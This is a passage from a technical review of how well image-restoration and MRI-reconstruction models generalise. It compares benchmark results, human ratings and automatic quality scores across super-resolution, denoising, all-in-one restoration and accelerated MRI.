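| SwinIR | 22.61 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| RealESRNet | 22.67 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The average PSNRs differ by at most 0.21 dB, yet BSRNet passes more than twice as many cases as RealESRNet. Even BSRNet does worse than a small specialist model in 41 of the 100 cases.

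For networks trained to produce realistic images, Zhang and colleagues set the reference lines with two existing general models instead of specialist models. The acceptance rate for these networks therefore measures only how they compare with another general model.

### Widening the range of training degradations

BSRNet and RealESRNet both come from projects that tried to solve the problem by randomising the training degradations. The second project, Real-ESRGAN (2021), passes each clean image through a chain of randomly chosen operations:

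degraded image = (d_s ∘ … ∘ d₂ ∘ d₁)(clean image)

Each d is an operation such as blurring, resizing, adding noise or compressing, with a random strength. The chain repeats the sequence, as happens when someone compresses a photograph, then shrinks and recompresses it for a website. The network trains on so many combinations that memorising any one would help little.

Liu and colleagues found, using their index, that the generative models from both projects generalised better than other super-resolution methods on most of their test sets. The SEAL results are less encouraging, because its 100 cases come from the same two randomised recipes. Most of the failures of BSRNet and RealESRNet were therefore on degradations that the recipes were meant to cover.

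Harsher training does not always help either. *Adaptive Blind All-in-One Image Restoration* (Serrano-Lozano, Herranz and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of pre-training a network called ABAIR for five standard tasks. The network averaged 29.50 dB without this pre-training and 30.63 dB after pre-training with one simulated degradation per image. Applying two degradations to the whole image lowered the average to 27.68 dB, which is worse than no pre-training and about twice the squared error of using one degradation. Placing the two degradations in separate regions of the image gave the best result, 31.11 dB. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues suggest that two overlapping degradations destroyed too much of the image for the network to learn from it. These scores are all for familiar degradations, so heavy randomisation might still help on unfamiliar ones.

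GenDeg replaces hand-written simulations with a diffusion model that adds degradations such as haze or rain to clean photographs. This reverses the method of Yang and colleagues, who generated clean versions of degraded photographs. Because the clean image in each of GenDeg's pairs is real, the restoration network does not learn to reproduce invented detail. But if the diffusion model alters the scene as well as adding haze, the restoration network learns to make false changes. The diffusion model also learns degradations from existing examples, so it can produce new varieties of haze more readily than a kind of damage absent from those examples.

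### One model for many degradations

An all-in-one model uses a single network to handle several degradations, typically rain, haze, noise, motion blur and low light. Researchers hope that a network trained on all five will learn what they have in common, the underlying scenes, and use this to handle a sixth degradation.

BaryIR, by Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Continuous Wasserstein Barycenter Space for Generalized All-in-One Image Restoration*, builds this idea into the network. An encoder turns each degraded image into features, and each type of degradation k produces its own distribution of features, Pₖ. BaryIR then looks for one shared distribution Q that is as close as possible to all of them:

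minimise Σₖ λₖ W(Pₖ, Q)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the features must move to turn one distribution into the other, and λₖ is the weight of each type. The solution Q is the barycentre, a kind of average. Subtracting the shared part leaves a second set of features, which mostly hold information about the particular degradation. The decoder uses both sets of features to restore the image.

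After training on the five usual degradations, BaryIR scored 27.94 dB on heavily compressed JPEG images and 20.84 dB on underwater photographs. The next-best method on both, MoCE-IR, scored 26.42 and 18.66 dB.

Stronger degradation was harder to remove. When Tang and colleagues trained a version on noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 50, it scored 31.54 dB at 25 and 28.25 dB at 50, but only 22.85 dB at 75. Some loss is inevitable because stronger noise hides more of the scene. Doubling the noise from 25 to 50 lowered the score by 3.3 dB. At the same rate per doubling, going from 50 to 75 would lower it by about 1.9 dB, but it fell by 5.4 dB. The extra 3.5 dB, which more than doubles the squared error, is a rough estimate of the loss caused by the unfamiliar noise level.

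The results for rain were similarly asymmetric. A version trained on heavy rain scored 36.69 dB on light rain, 1.4 dB below the version trained on light rain. The version trained on light rain scored only 17.30 dB on heavy rain.

Tang and colleagues also removed low light, then blur, then noise from the training data, leaving only haze and rain. They tested each resulting model on unseen degradations. BaryIR had the highest PSNR throughout and lost the least as training types were removed. DiffUIR and MoCE-IR, which also try to separate shared features from degradation-specific ones, did better than PromptIR and DA-RCOT, which do not. Removing a type also removes its training images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having fewer types from that of having fewer images.

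The failures resemble those in the rain experiment. In one photograph BaryIR kept unusually bright rain streaks, apparently treating them as part of the scene. In an underwater image with JPEG compression, it corrected the colours but kept the compression artefacts and smoothed away real texture.

### Large pretrained image generators

A generator trained on a very large collection of images may already have learned enough about how clean images look to restore degraded ones. Rajagopalan and Patel (2026) tested this in *Your Pre-trained Diffusion Model Secretly Knows Restoration* with FLUX, an image generator whose 12 billion parameters they left unchanged. They added noise to a degraded image and had FLUX remove it, guided by a prompt. Written instructions such as "remove haze" did not work. FLUX removed the added noise but left the haze.

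A text encoder normally converts an instruction into lists of numbers for the generator. Rajagopalan and Patel instead optimised these numbers directly, using pairs of degraded and clean images, and learned a separate prompt for each degradation. During training they also moved the noisy images gradually from degraded to clean, because the generator passes through such intermediate states when it restores an image. With both changes, FLUX removed haze, rain, snow and blur, and corrected low light.

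The results on unfamiliar data depend on the metric. On a collection of blurred images from outside the training set, FLUX had the best MUSIQ score of the six models tested, 72.7, but its PSNR was 22.80 dB against FoundIR's 27.87 dB, so its squared error was about three times as large. On TOLED, a set of photographs taken through a transparent OLED screen, FLUX's PSNR was 18.05 dB against FoundIR's 28.08 dB, or ten times the squared error. Part of the gap arises because FLUX compresses images before restoring them, which loses some detail. For TOLED, Rajagopalan and Patel also had to choose FLUX's prompts themselves, and they used the ones for low light and blur because the damage looked similar.

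Using models of this size also weakens the experimental design. Rajagopalan and Patel know which degradations they used to train the prompts, but FLUX's own training images almost certainly included hazy, snowy and blurred photographs. They also compared FLUX with published versions of the other models, each trained on its own data, so a degradation that is new to one model may have been in another's training data.

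### What a lead over a rival means

Most papers report generalisation as how much better one model does than another on an unseen degradation. The table converts some results from 2026 into squared error. FIT, a network from He and colleagues, adjusts how it divides an image into patches according to the degradation it detects. JIT is their baseline with fixed patches. RestoreMore, from Gao and colleagues, adds small modules for new degradations to an existing network, in this case Perceive-IR.

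| Unseen degradation | Models compared | Rival (dB) | New model (dB) | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sensor noise | FIT and JIT | 29.21 | 29.78 | 12% |
| JPEG compression | FIT and JIT | 27.63 | 28.11 | 10% |
| Defocus blur | FIT and JIT | 23.41 | 23.94 | 11% |
| JPEG compression | BaryIR and MoCE-IR | 26.42 | 27.94 | 30% |
| Underwater | BaryIR and MoCE-IR | 18.66 | 20.84 | 39% |
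| Real sensor noise | RestoreMore and Perceive-IR | 24.53 | 24.61 | 2% |
| Underwater | RestoreMore and Perceive-IR | 21.77 | 21.92 | 3% |

On real sensor noise, FIT's typical pixel error is about 8.3 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 8.8 for JIT. He and colleagues take the gains as a sign that FIT has learned something transferable about degradations. But FIT also led JIT on the simulated noise it trained on, by 1.53 dB, or 30 percent less squared error, and that lead shrank to 0.57 dB on real noise. FIT is still the better choice, but the comparison provides no evidence that it copes better with the change from simulated to real noise.

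BaryIR provides stronger evidence. It led MoCE-IR by only 0.47 dB on average over the five training tasks, but by 1.52 and 2.18 dB on the two unseen types. Its lead over Restormer, the network it extends, was 3.26 dB on the training tasks, but fell to 2.34 dB on JPEG compression and rose to 3.50 dB on underwater images.

Scores from different papers are hard to combine. The real sensor noise comes from SIDD, a collection of smartphone photographs. *Learning Adaptive Dynamical Features via Multi-τ Liquid-Mamba for All-in-one Image Restoration* (2026) reports 24.69 dB on it, ahead of every model in its comparison. *DRNet* (2026) reports 28.23 dB, and even the baseline JIT has 29.21 dB. JIT scored 1.4 dB below Perceive-IR on simulated noise, so it would be surprising if JIT were truly almost 5 dB better than Perceive-IR on real noise. More likely, the researchers trained the models or prepared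 the test images differently. *MDIRNET* (2026) reports 39.91 dB on SIDD, with about a tenth of FIT's squared error. This suggests how much room for improvement remains, though the networks may differ in training data as well as design.

A lead over another model is also little evidence that either model did well. *Learning Domain-Aware Task Prompt Representations for Multi-Domain All-in-One Image Restoration* (2026) describes its model as having "extremely strong zero-shot capability" after it beat MoCE-IR by 0.92 dB on removing reflected highlights and 0.55 dB on removing snow. Those leads correspond to 19 and 12 percent less squared error, but MoCE-IR could have left most of the snow in place. Comparing both outputs with the unrestored input would show whether either model had helped.

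Serrano-Lozano and colleagues provide a better measure. They tested ABAIR on three unseen degradations, then trained a small additional module for each one and tested it again. The last column shows ABAIR's improvement over the best rival before this extra training, as a fraction of its improvement afterwards.

| Degradation | Best rival (dB) | ABAIR before training on it (dB) | ABAIR after training on it (dB) | Share of the distance covered before training |
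|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 18.51 | 18.71 | 24.19 | 4% |
| Reduced colour depth | 24.73 | 25.25 | 29.14 | 12% |
| JPEG compression | 26.90 | 29.20 | 30.82 | 59% |

ABAIR outperformed every competing method on all three degradations, but its results were close to its results after training on the degradation only for JPEG compression. On snow, its squared error was three and a half times as large before that training as afterwards.

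## Tests on real photographs, with and without a reference

A real degraded photograph has no clean original, unlike the images in a controlled experiment. Researchers can either photograph the same scene again under better conditions to get a reference image, or judge the restoration without one.

### Photographing the same scene twice

Sensor noise is the easiest real degradation to capture in pairs, because one camera can take both a noisy and a nearly clean picture by changing the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) and the exposure time. A high ISO allows a short exposure but amplifies the noise along with the weak signal. The longer exposure needed at a low ISO collects more light and gives a cleaner image.

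Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, used this to build the Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND), which has 50 scenes from four cameras. They took each reference image at the camera's lowest ISO. For the noisy version, they multiplied the ISO by n and divided the exposure time by n, which in theory leaves the brightness unchanged.

In practice the two photographs never matched exactly, even with a weighted tripod and remote control. Plötz and Roth made four corrections:

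- They marked moving objects by hand and left them out of the test.
- They rescaled the reference's brightness, because a camera's ISO and exposure time are never exact.
- They shifted the reference by a fraction of a pixel to undo vibration.
- They subtracted smooth brightness differences, such as those from passing clouds or flickering lamps.

The brightness correction relies on a model of the noise:

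x = clip(y + ε), where the variance of ε is β₁y + β₂

Here y is the true brightness and x is the recorded brightness. The term β₁y comes from the random arrival of photons and grows with brightness. The term β₂ comes from the electronics. "Clip" means that the sensor cannot record values below black or above white. In very dark areas, clipping removes the lowest readings, so the average reading is too bright. Plötz and Roth's fitting method accounts for both effects.

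They checked the corrections on simulated pairs, for which they knew the true image. Correction raised the reference's score against the true image from 43.1 dB to 53.7 dB, which means its squared error fell by more than 90%.

They then tested denoisers, including BM3D, a classical method from 2007 that finds similar patches in an image and filters them together. The learned methods were MLP, a neural network, and TNRD, a trained sequence of filters. The table gives the denoisers' PSNR in decibels. For the middle column, they first rescaled the brightness values so that the noise was about equally strong everywhere.

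| Method | Raw sensor data | Raw data with noise evened out | Finished colour photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |

Newer methods such as TNRD outperformed BM3D on synthetic noise, so researchers had believed they were better. On real noise, BM3D's squared error in the middle column was 28 percent lower than that of either learned method. On finished photographs, TNRD scored slightly worse than no denoising, and K-SVD, another older method, beat BM3D with a score of 36.55 dB.

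Part of the explanation is that the real noise was weak. In the raw data it had a standard deviation of about 2.7 brightness levels out of 255, whereas most synthetic tests use at least 10. The available versions of MLP were trained on noise of 10, 25 and 35, so they corrected for much stronger noise than the photographs contained. This does not explain TNRD's result, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it that covered the real range. Real noise also differs in form from synthetic noise, because its strength varies with brightness and, in finished photographs, the camera's processing has spread it across neighbouring pixels and colours.

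Anaya and Barbu (2014) had found the same reversal in *RENOIR*, using 120 low-light scenes photographed with three other cameras. MLP and a second learned method beat BM3D on grey images with synthetic noise but did worse than BM3D on the real photographs.

### How networks overtook BM3D

DND has no training images, so the first networks tested on it had learned from other data. *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017) narrowly beat BM3D with a network trained on synthetic noise, but reported that DnCNN, a widely used network, failed to remove the real noise.

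Better training data then greatly improved denoising results. UPI (2019) makes simulated noise more realistic by converting ordinary photographs back into approximate raw sensor data before adding the noise. *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) still counts it among the top methods on DND's raw images. Researchers could also train on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs, notably from SIDD. According to *TM-BSN* (2026), SIDD contains about 30,000 noisy images of ten scenes, taken with five smartphones.

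*Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) reported a lead of 3.76 dB over BM3D on DND's raw images, or 58 percent less squared error. *Teacher-Guided Causal Interventions for Image Denoising* (2026) reports 40.45 dB on DND's finished photographs, or about a quarter of BM3D's squared error. The next-best model in its comparison is nearly tied, at 40.44 dB.

That model also scores 40.48 dB on SIDD, but only after additional training for each of the two collections. The all-in-one models that had not trained on real sensor noise scored between 24 and 30 dB on SIDD, which means their squared error was at least ten times as large. Networks now remove real noise well in-distribution, that is, when they have trained on similar noise.

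Their advantage can be much smaller on other photographs. *Net2Net* (2025) compares denoisers on PolyU, another collection of real noisy photographs. BM3D scored 37.40 dB. Restormer, a network from 2022, scored 37.66 dB, which is only 6 percent less squared error, and DnCNN did worse than BM3D, at 36.08 dB. The paper's own method, which combines a pretrained network with an untrained one, reached 38.82 dB.

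In *Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression*, Brummer and De Vleeschouwer (2025) use RawNIND, a varied collection of paired raw photographs, to help denoisers handle new cameras. They built one denoiser that works on the sensor's original mosaic of single-colour pixels and another that works on full-colour images before the camera's later processing. The first is faster, but the second generalises better to different sensors.

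### What a reference image cannot certify

A reference image is also a photograph, so it has noise too. Anaya and Barbu measured this noise by taking one low-noise picture before the noisy ones and another after. If each low-noise picture has independent noise of variance σ², the difference between them has variance 2σ², so half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of one picture. Their low-noise pictures averaged 37 to 40 dB, depending on the camera, and a perfect restoration would score no higher than that when compared with one of them.

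The DND references are far more accurate, but their errors still affect the scores. If the references are as accurate as in the simulation, at 53.7 dB, their errors contribute about a fifth of the squared error in BM3D's best score, and they would contribute a larger share for a better denoiser.

Averaging many noisy pictures is another way to make a reference. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* describes the Nam collection, which uses 500 pictures of each scene. Plötz and Roth point out that averaging does not remove the bias from clipping, and that taking more pictures gives the scene more time to change.

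Both pictures in a DND pair also use the same lens, aperture and focus. If the lens blurs the scene, it blurs the reference too, and a model that correctly removed the blur would lose points. These references can therefore test how well a model removes noise, but not how well it corrects every flaw in the photograph.

The need for a still scene is harder to overcome. Anaya and Barbu discarded any scene whose two low-noise pictures differed too much (a PSNR below 34 dB), and Plötz and Roth excluded anything that moved. Yet people often use short, noisy exposures because the subject is moving, as with children indoors or traffic at night. A good score on still scenes doesn't show how a model handles noise and motion together.

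*Beyond Ground-Truth* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that the reference images in standard training sets vary in quality. Most score between 5 and 8 on automatic quality measures, while the best images score about 9. The paper argues that a network trained to match these references learns to produce images of average quality. The argument depends on the automatic measures, which have problems of their own.

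### Asking people to judge

Yin and colleagues had people judge the restored images instead of using reference images or automatic scores. Their study, published in March 2026, used 20 models to restore 354 degraded images, giving 7,080 results. Of the inputs, 207 were real degraded images, such as old photographs and surveillance footage. The other 147 were good photographs that the researchers degraded by computer, using milder settings than usual so that the subject remained recognisable.

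Fifty-six professional annotators from the digital art industry rated the results on four scales:

- **Detail**, from −3 (almost none restored) to +3 (overwhelming false detail), with 0 as the right amount.
- **Sharpness**, from −3 (as blurred as the input) to +3 (harsh, haloed edges), again with 0 as ideal.
- **Meaning**, from 0 (the subject is missing or unrecognisable) to 4 (its structure is natural and consistent with the input).
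- **Overall quality**, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 4 (fully satisfactory), with 2 as the threshold for an acceptable result.

Separate scales make it possible to tell why a result failed, because a blurred face and a sharp face with the wrong features could get the same overall score. When the researchers had a tenth of the images rated again, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters could judge whether a result was plausible and fitted the degraded input, but for the real images nobody could check the result against the scene.

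The next table averages the published overall scores by model family.

| Family | Number of models | Average overall score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 13 | 2.26 | 1.47 to 2.78 |
| General image editors | 2 | 1.67 | 1.40 to 1.94 |
| Pixel-error networks | 2 | 1.53 | 1.43 to 1.63 |
| Adversarial networks | 3 | 1.41 | 1.25 to 1.55 |

Eleven of the 13 diffusion models averaged above 2, and no model from another family did. HYPIR was the best. The result for general editors comes from only two models, FLUX and the original Nano Banana, so it is weak evidence about their successors. These two also varied most from subject to subject, and they sometimes changed what was in the picture, in one case moving a pair of shoes.

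Even for diffusion models, quality depended heavily on the subject and the degradation. The figures below cover the 13 diffusion models only.

| Subject or degradation | Average overall score | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal fur | 2.77 | 2.11 | 3.17 |
| Hands and feet | 2.33 | 1.55 | 3.05 |
| Text | 2.10 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| Crowds | 1.63 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Camera noise | 2.33 | 1.46 | 3.12 |
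| Old film | 2.11 | 1.46 | 2.68 |
| Surveillance footage | 1.86 | 1.21 | 2.25 |
| Motion blur | 1.42 | 0.64 | 2.43 |

Fur may be easier partly because people are less likely to notice mistakes in it. Many arrangements of hair look natural, whereas a sixth finger or a misspelled word is plainly wrong. A high score for fur is therefore weak evidence that the model recovered the actual hairs. In crowds, each face covers only a few pixels, so the model has to infer most of the face from its prior.

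Motion blur, old film, low light and surveillance footage were difficult for every family. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information in the input. HAT, a pixel-error network, averaged 0.00 on motion blur, which means every rater found every result completely unacceptable.

Some groups are very small. The published averages are consistent with two ratings per result, which would mean only seven photographs with motion blur and five of crowds. The subject scores appear to come from the computer-degraded photographs, and the degradation scores from the real ones. The large differences in the table are informative, but a gap of a few tenths between two models on crowds is not.

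### From too little detail to too much

Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem in restoration is shifting from missing detail to excessive or false detail, because only the newer families, diffusion models and general editors, sometimes added too much detail. The diffusion models made skin look coarse, exaggerated the weave of fabric, and filled street scenes with chaotic lines around railings and lanterns.

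Too little detail is still the more common failure. Most detail scores across the 20 models were between −2 and −1. Diffusion models came closest to 0 overall, but the same model could produce too little detail in one image and too much in another.

This makes the problem hard to fix with a single setting. DiffBIR, one of the diffusion models, has a control for how strongly its prior guides the result. One setting scored 2.82 on hands and 1.80 on aerial views, and another scored 2.59 and 2.40. A user can look at the results and choose the better one, but an automatic system needs a reliable way to compare them.

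### How well automatic quality scores agree with people

No-reference quality scores are the usual automatic way to choose. Yin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between six of these scores and their raters' judgments. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.16 for NIQE, 0.18 for PI, 0.36 for MANIQA, 0.38 for MUSIQ, 0.39 for CLIP-IQA and 0.41 for DeQA-Score.

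A rank correlation ρ can be converted into the chance that a quality score and the raters prefer the same image from a random pair. If both sets of scores follow a joint bell curve, this chance is

½ + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

The figure is about 63 percent for MUSIQ and ranges from 55 to 64 percent across the six scores, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The same scores do much better on the images they were designed for. On LIVEW, a collection of ordinary photographs with real flaws, MUSIQ's rank correlation with human ratings is 0.79 and DeQA-Score's is 0.89. Restored images contain different flaws, such as crisp but malformed hands, so the quality scores are affected by distribution shift too. Yin and colleagues trained their own score on 90 percent of their ratings and reached a correlation of 0.66 on the rest, which is a clear improvement. But the test images came from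 the same 20 models, so the correlation might be lower on restorations by a new model.

Averaging a score over many images makes a ranking of models more reliable by reducing random errors, but it does not remove a consistent bias towards one kind of image. *ScaleResfusion* (2026) reports such a bias towards sharpness, contrast and rich texture. In its examples, the rival model TSD-SR scores higher than ScaleResfusion on MUSIQ and MANIQA, although TSD-SR's images have stronger artefacts and are further from the references. A ranking based on these scores may therefore put models that add false texture ahead of more accurate ones. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) argues more broadly that generative models have weakened the link between quality scores and human judgement.

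Training a model to maximise a quality score makes the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues warn that such training can produce images that look unrealistic to people but still get high scores. Their model is also trained on quality scores, but it assembles each image from a limited set of learned features, which makes such images less likely. It leads its rivals on the scores used in training. On LFW-Test, a set of real face photographs, it also leads on CLIP-IQA, a score not used in its training for faces, but only by 0.790 to 0.788.

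### UniRes: photographs with several degradations at once

Real photographs often have more than one flaw. *UniRes* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reflects this in its test set, DiversePhotos, which contains 160 photographs that each have at least two real degradations. Low resolution, motion blur, poor focus and noise are each the main problem in 40 of them.

UniRes is a diffusion model trained on these four problems separately. At each step of a restoration, it makes one prediction εₖ for each task k, such as deblurring or denoising, and combines them:

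combined prediction = Σₖ wₖ εₖ, where the weights wₖ add up to 1

A blurred night photograph might need a large weight for deblurring and a small one for denoising. For each photograph, a program tries up to 1,512 combinations of weights and keeps the one whose result has the highest MUSIQ score.

UniRes then scored 68.2 on MUSIQ, well ahead of its best rival, StableSR, at 61.4. But the program had selected every image by its MUSIQ score, so this lead is weak evidence of better restoration. On the two other quality scores, UniRes only slightly beat its best rival, DiffBIR, by 0.652 to 0.645 on CLIP-IQA and 0.502 to 0.492 on MANIQA. When Zhou and colleagues predicted the weights from the photograph instead of searching for them, UniRes's MUSIQ score dropped to 61.9 and it fell behind DiffBIR on both other scores.

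One of their experiments also shows that a quality score can rise when information about the scene is lost. Using only its enlargement task, UniRes scored 53.5 on MUSIQ. The score rose to 61.4 when the researchers first shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and stretched it back. Shrinking leaves only a sixteenth of the pixels, so the model's output contains more invented detail, which raises the MUSIQ score.

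PSNR and MUSIQ also conflict on RealSR, a set of real low-resolution photographs with references. Of the five models that Zhou and colleagues compared, DACLIP-IR had the highest PSNR, 25.11 dB, but the lowest MUSIQ, 46.7. DiffBIR had the highest MUSIQ, 69.3, and a PSNR of 23.51 dB. The perception-distortion tradeoff predicts some conflict of this kind, so neither ranking alone can show which model is best.

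### RealRestorer: a model as the judge

Yang and colleagues tested RealRestorer, the model they had trained on simulated and real degradations, on 464 degraded photographs from the web. The set covers nine problems, including rain, haze, reflections and lens flare. There are no references, so a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, rates how clean each photograph is before and after restoration, up to a maximum of 5. A second measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network's features to compute how much the restored image differs from the degraded input. The final score combines them:

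score = 0.2 × (1 − LPIPS) × (improvement in cleanliness)

If a photograph improves from 2 to 4 with an LPIPS of 0.4, it scores 0.2 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.24. Returning the input unchanged scores 0. The LPIPS term is meant to penalise changes to the scene, but it also penalises removing thick haze, which changes the image a great deal.

Nano Banana Pro scored highest with 0.153, followed by GPT-Image-1.5 with 0.150 and RealRestorer with 0.146. RealRestorer reached at most 0.122 when trained only on simulated degradations, so adding real ones seems to have helped. However, Yang and colleagues used the same vision-language model to select training images, which may favour RealRestorer.

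Thirty-two people also ranked the results of five models. Their top three were in the same order as under the automatic score, with Nano Banana Pro ranked first 32 percent of the time, GPT-Image-1.5 24 percent and RealRestorer 22 percent. For individual images, the automatic score agreed only weakly with the human rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

On a separate set of 750 real photographs with references, the ranking changed. RealRestorer had the highest average PSNR, 21.45 dB, ahead of Nano Banana Pro at 20.37 dB. GPT-Image-1.5, which people ranked second on the web photographs, scored 12.89 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 58 brightness levels out of 255. Some of that error may come from small shifts in position or colour that a viewer would hardly mind.

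## Evidence from MRI, where the raw measurements are kept

MRI avoids the main difficulties of testing on photographs, because the forward model is known from physics and a full scan provides its own reference image. The 2019 fastMRI challenge, described in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020), used 1,594 complete knee scans from New York University. The organisers made reference images from all the measurements, then deleted most of the measurements and asked competitors to recover the images from the rest. Both versions come from one scan, so the patient cannot have moved between them. Errors also have clear consequences, since a doctor may miss a cartilage tear or treat one that does not exist.

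Deleting measurements after a scan still only simulates skipping them. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, point out that the signal fades during a scan, so a scanner that skips measurements may record slightly different values. They recommend testing reconstruction methods on such scans before any clinical use.

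### From a full scan to an accelerated one

Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, explain the physics of an accelerated scan. In tests of the fastMRI kind, the process runs as follows:

1. The scanner applies magnetic fields that vary across the body to measure each wave pattern in the image. Researchers call the grid of these measurements k-space. Its centre holds the broad shapes, and its edges hold the fine detail.
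2. Several receiver coils record at once, 15 of them in the fastMRI knee scans. Each coil picks up nearby tissue most strongly.
3. A program keeps some lines of k-space and deletes the others. At fourfold acceleration it keeps a quarter of them, for example the central 8 percent plus evenly spaced lines farther out.
4. Putting zeros in the gaps and reversing the Fourier transform gives an image with overlapping ghost copies of the body, an effect called aliasing.
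5. The reconstruction method uses the differences between the coils, together with its prior, to remove the ghosts.
6. Researchers compare the result with the reference image from all the lines.

For coil i, the forward model is

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise

where Sᵢ is the coil's sensitivity, F the Fourier transform and M the deletion of the skipped lines.

The extra coils matter a great deal. With 15 coils, even an eightfold accelerated scan contains more numbers than the image has pixels, although the problem is still ill-conditioned because the coils record overlapping information. In the 2019 challenge, the average SSIM was 0.895 at eightfold acceleration with all the coils and 0.707 at fourfold acceleration with a simulated single coil. The weakest eightfold multi-coil entry scored 0.874, while the best single-coil entry scored 0.754. The reference images were computed differently in the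 two tracks, but the gap between the tracks is far larger than any gap between the leading networks within a track.

### Trained, untrained and classical methods on the same tests

If networks are fragile because they learn from examples, methods that learn little or nothing should hold up better. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) tested this with three kinds of method at fourfold acceleration.

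They trained two networks on full scans. The U-Net is a simple network that turns an image with ghosts into a clean one. VarNet, the leading network at the time, works on k-space in repeated steps:

new estimate = k − μM(k − k̃) + G(k)

Here k is the current estimate of k-space and k̃ is the measurements. The middle term pulls the estimate back towards the measurements, with a learned step size μ, and G is a correction computed by a network.

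ConvDecoder is an untrained network. It starts with random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements from a single scan. It uses no other scans, so its only prior is a bias toward the images its structure produces most easily.

The classical method looks for the image x that minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − M F Sᵢ x‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁

H splits the image into small patterns at several scales (wavelets), and the second term favours images that need few of them. This method uses other scans only to choose a few settings such as λ.

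In the first test, Darestani and colleagues took ten randomly chosen knee images and searched for the small disturbances to the measurements that would most damage each method's results. They then tested every method on all of these disturbances. Every method was vulnerable to the disturbances designed for it. Those designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa. These findings support Genzel and colleagues' objection to testing only networks in this way. Because the search can miss the worst disturbance, the results cannot be used to rank the methods by stability.

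Three further tests changed the images instead:

- **A new dataset.** The researchers trained or tuned each method on fastMRI knees and tested it on 18 knee scans from Stanford. The Stanford slices are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, which gives a weaker signal relative to the noise.
- **A new anatomy.** They moved from knees to brains and from brains to knees, with 100 test images of each.
- **Harder images.** From 995 fastMRI knee images they picked the 100 on which a separate network, i-RIM, had the lowest SSIM.

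In each test, all the methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, and the method that did best on familiar images usually did best on the new ones too.

This seriously weakens the view that only learned methods are fragile. If the drop in accuracy came from a prior learned on the wrong scans, the classical method should hardly have dropped. When a network loses accuracy at a new hospital, the scans there may therefore be harder for any method. The test on hard images supports this explanation, since the scanner and the anatomy stayed the same. Those images contain more fine detail, and acceleration removes most of the measurements that record it.

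But methods can lose similar amounts of accuracy under a shift for different reasons. The classical method's score also falls when its regularization weight λ is badly chosen, and a few images of the new kind may be enough to correct λ. Similar average scores can also hide different kinds of error. After training on knees, the U-Net and VarNet left ghosting artifacts in some brain images, whereas the classical method leaves such artifacts with or without a shift.

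VarNet's result also depended on the researchers adjusting the Stanford data by hand, because VarNet handled the scans' different k-space resolution badly. A hospital that missed this step would have seen a larger drop in performance.

Darestani and colleagues also tested how well each method recovers small features, by sliding a bright patch of 3×3 pixels across an image and measuring the recovery at every position. VarNet and the classical method both recovered the patch least well in dark regions, so trained networks are not the only methods with weak spots. On 22 knee images with real abnormalities, VarNet had the smallest error inside the abnormal region, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the classical method. Ranking the methods by overall SSIM gave the same order. On this evidence, choosing the classical method for safety would mean losing more small detail. However, the sample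 is small, and a low error in a region does not prove that a radiologist would recognise the abnormality.

### Training on more kinds of scan

To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, researchers need a network trained on the new kind of scan. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, added this comparison and also measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on new scans beyond what a network's accuracy on familiar scans would predict. They plotted each network's score on new scans against its score on familiar ones and fitted a line to the scores of networks trained on the best single source. A training set improves effective robustness if networks trained on it lie above that line.

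They tried three shifts: from knees to brains, from several types of brain image to another type (T2) in which different tissues look bright, and from 1.5-tesla magnets to stronger 3-tesla ones. Each time, training on all the available sources put the networks above the line, and networks also trained on the new kind of scan did better still. All the networks were tested on the same images, so difficulty cannot explain this remaining gap. Trained networks therefore do lose accuracy because of what their training data included and left out, even if classical methods lose as much for other reasons.

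Training on more varied data did not measurably reduce performance. One network trained on both knee and brain scans performed as well as two networks trained on one anatomy each, even when Lin and Heckel halved the combined training set.

When a U-Net was trained on T2 brain images, its scores on both brains and knees rose for the first 15 passes through the data. After that, its score on knees fell while its score on brains kept rising slightly. Engineers who tested only on brains would have kept training without noticing that the network was becoming less robust.

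Lin and Heckel also tested whether a network trained on healthy people will erase signs of disease. They trained some networks on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities, and others on the same images plus 2,500 more with abnormalities. Both groups had essentially the same SSIM inside the abnormal regions, even when the abnormality covered less than 1 percent of the image, so the networks had evidently not just learned to fill in healthy tissue. This is reassuring about fourfold acceleration, where the measurements still determine much of the image, but the average SSIM could stay high even if a network occasionally missed a lesion.

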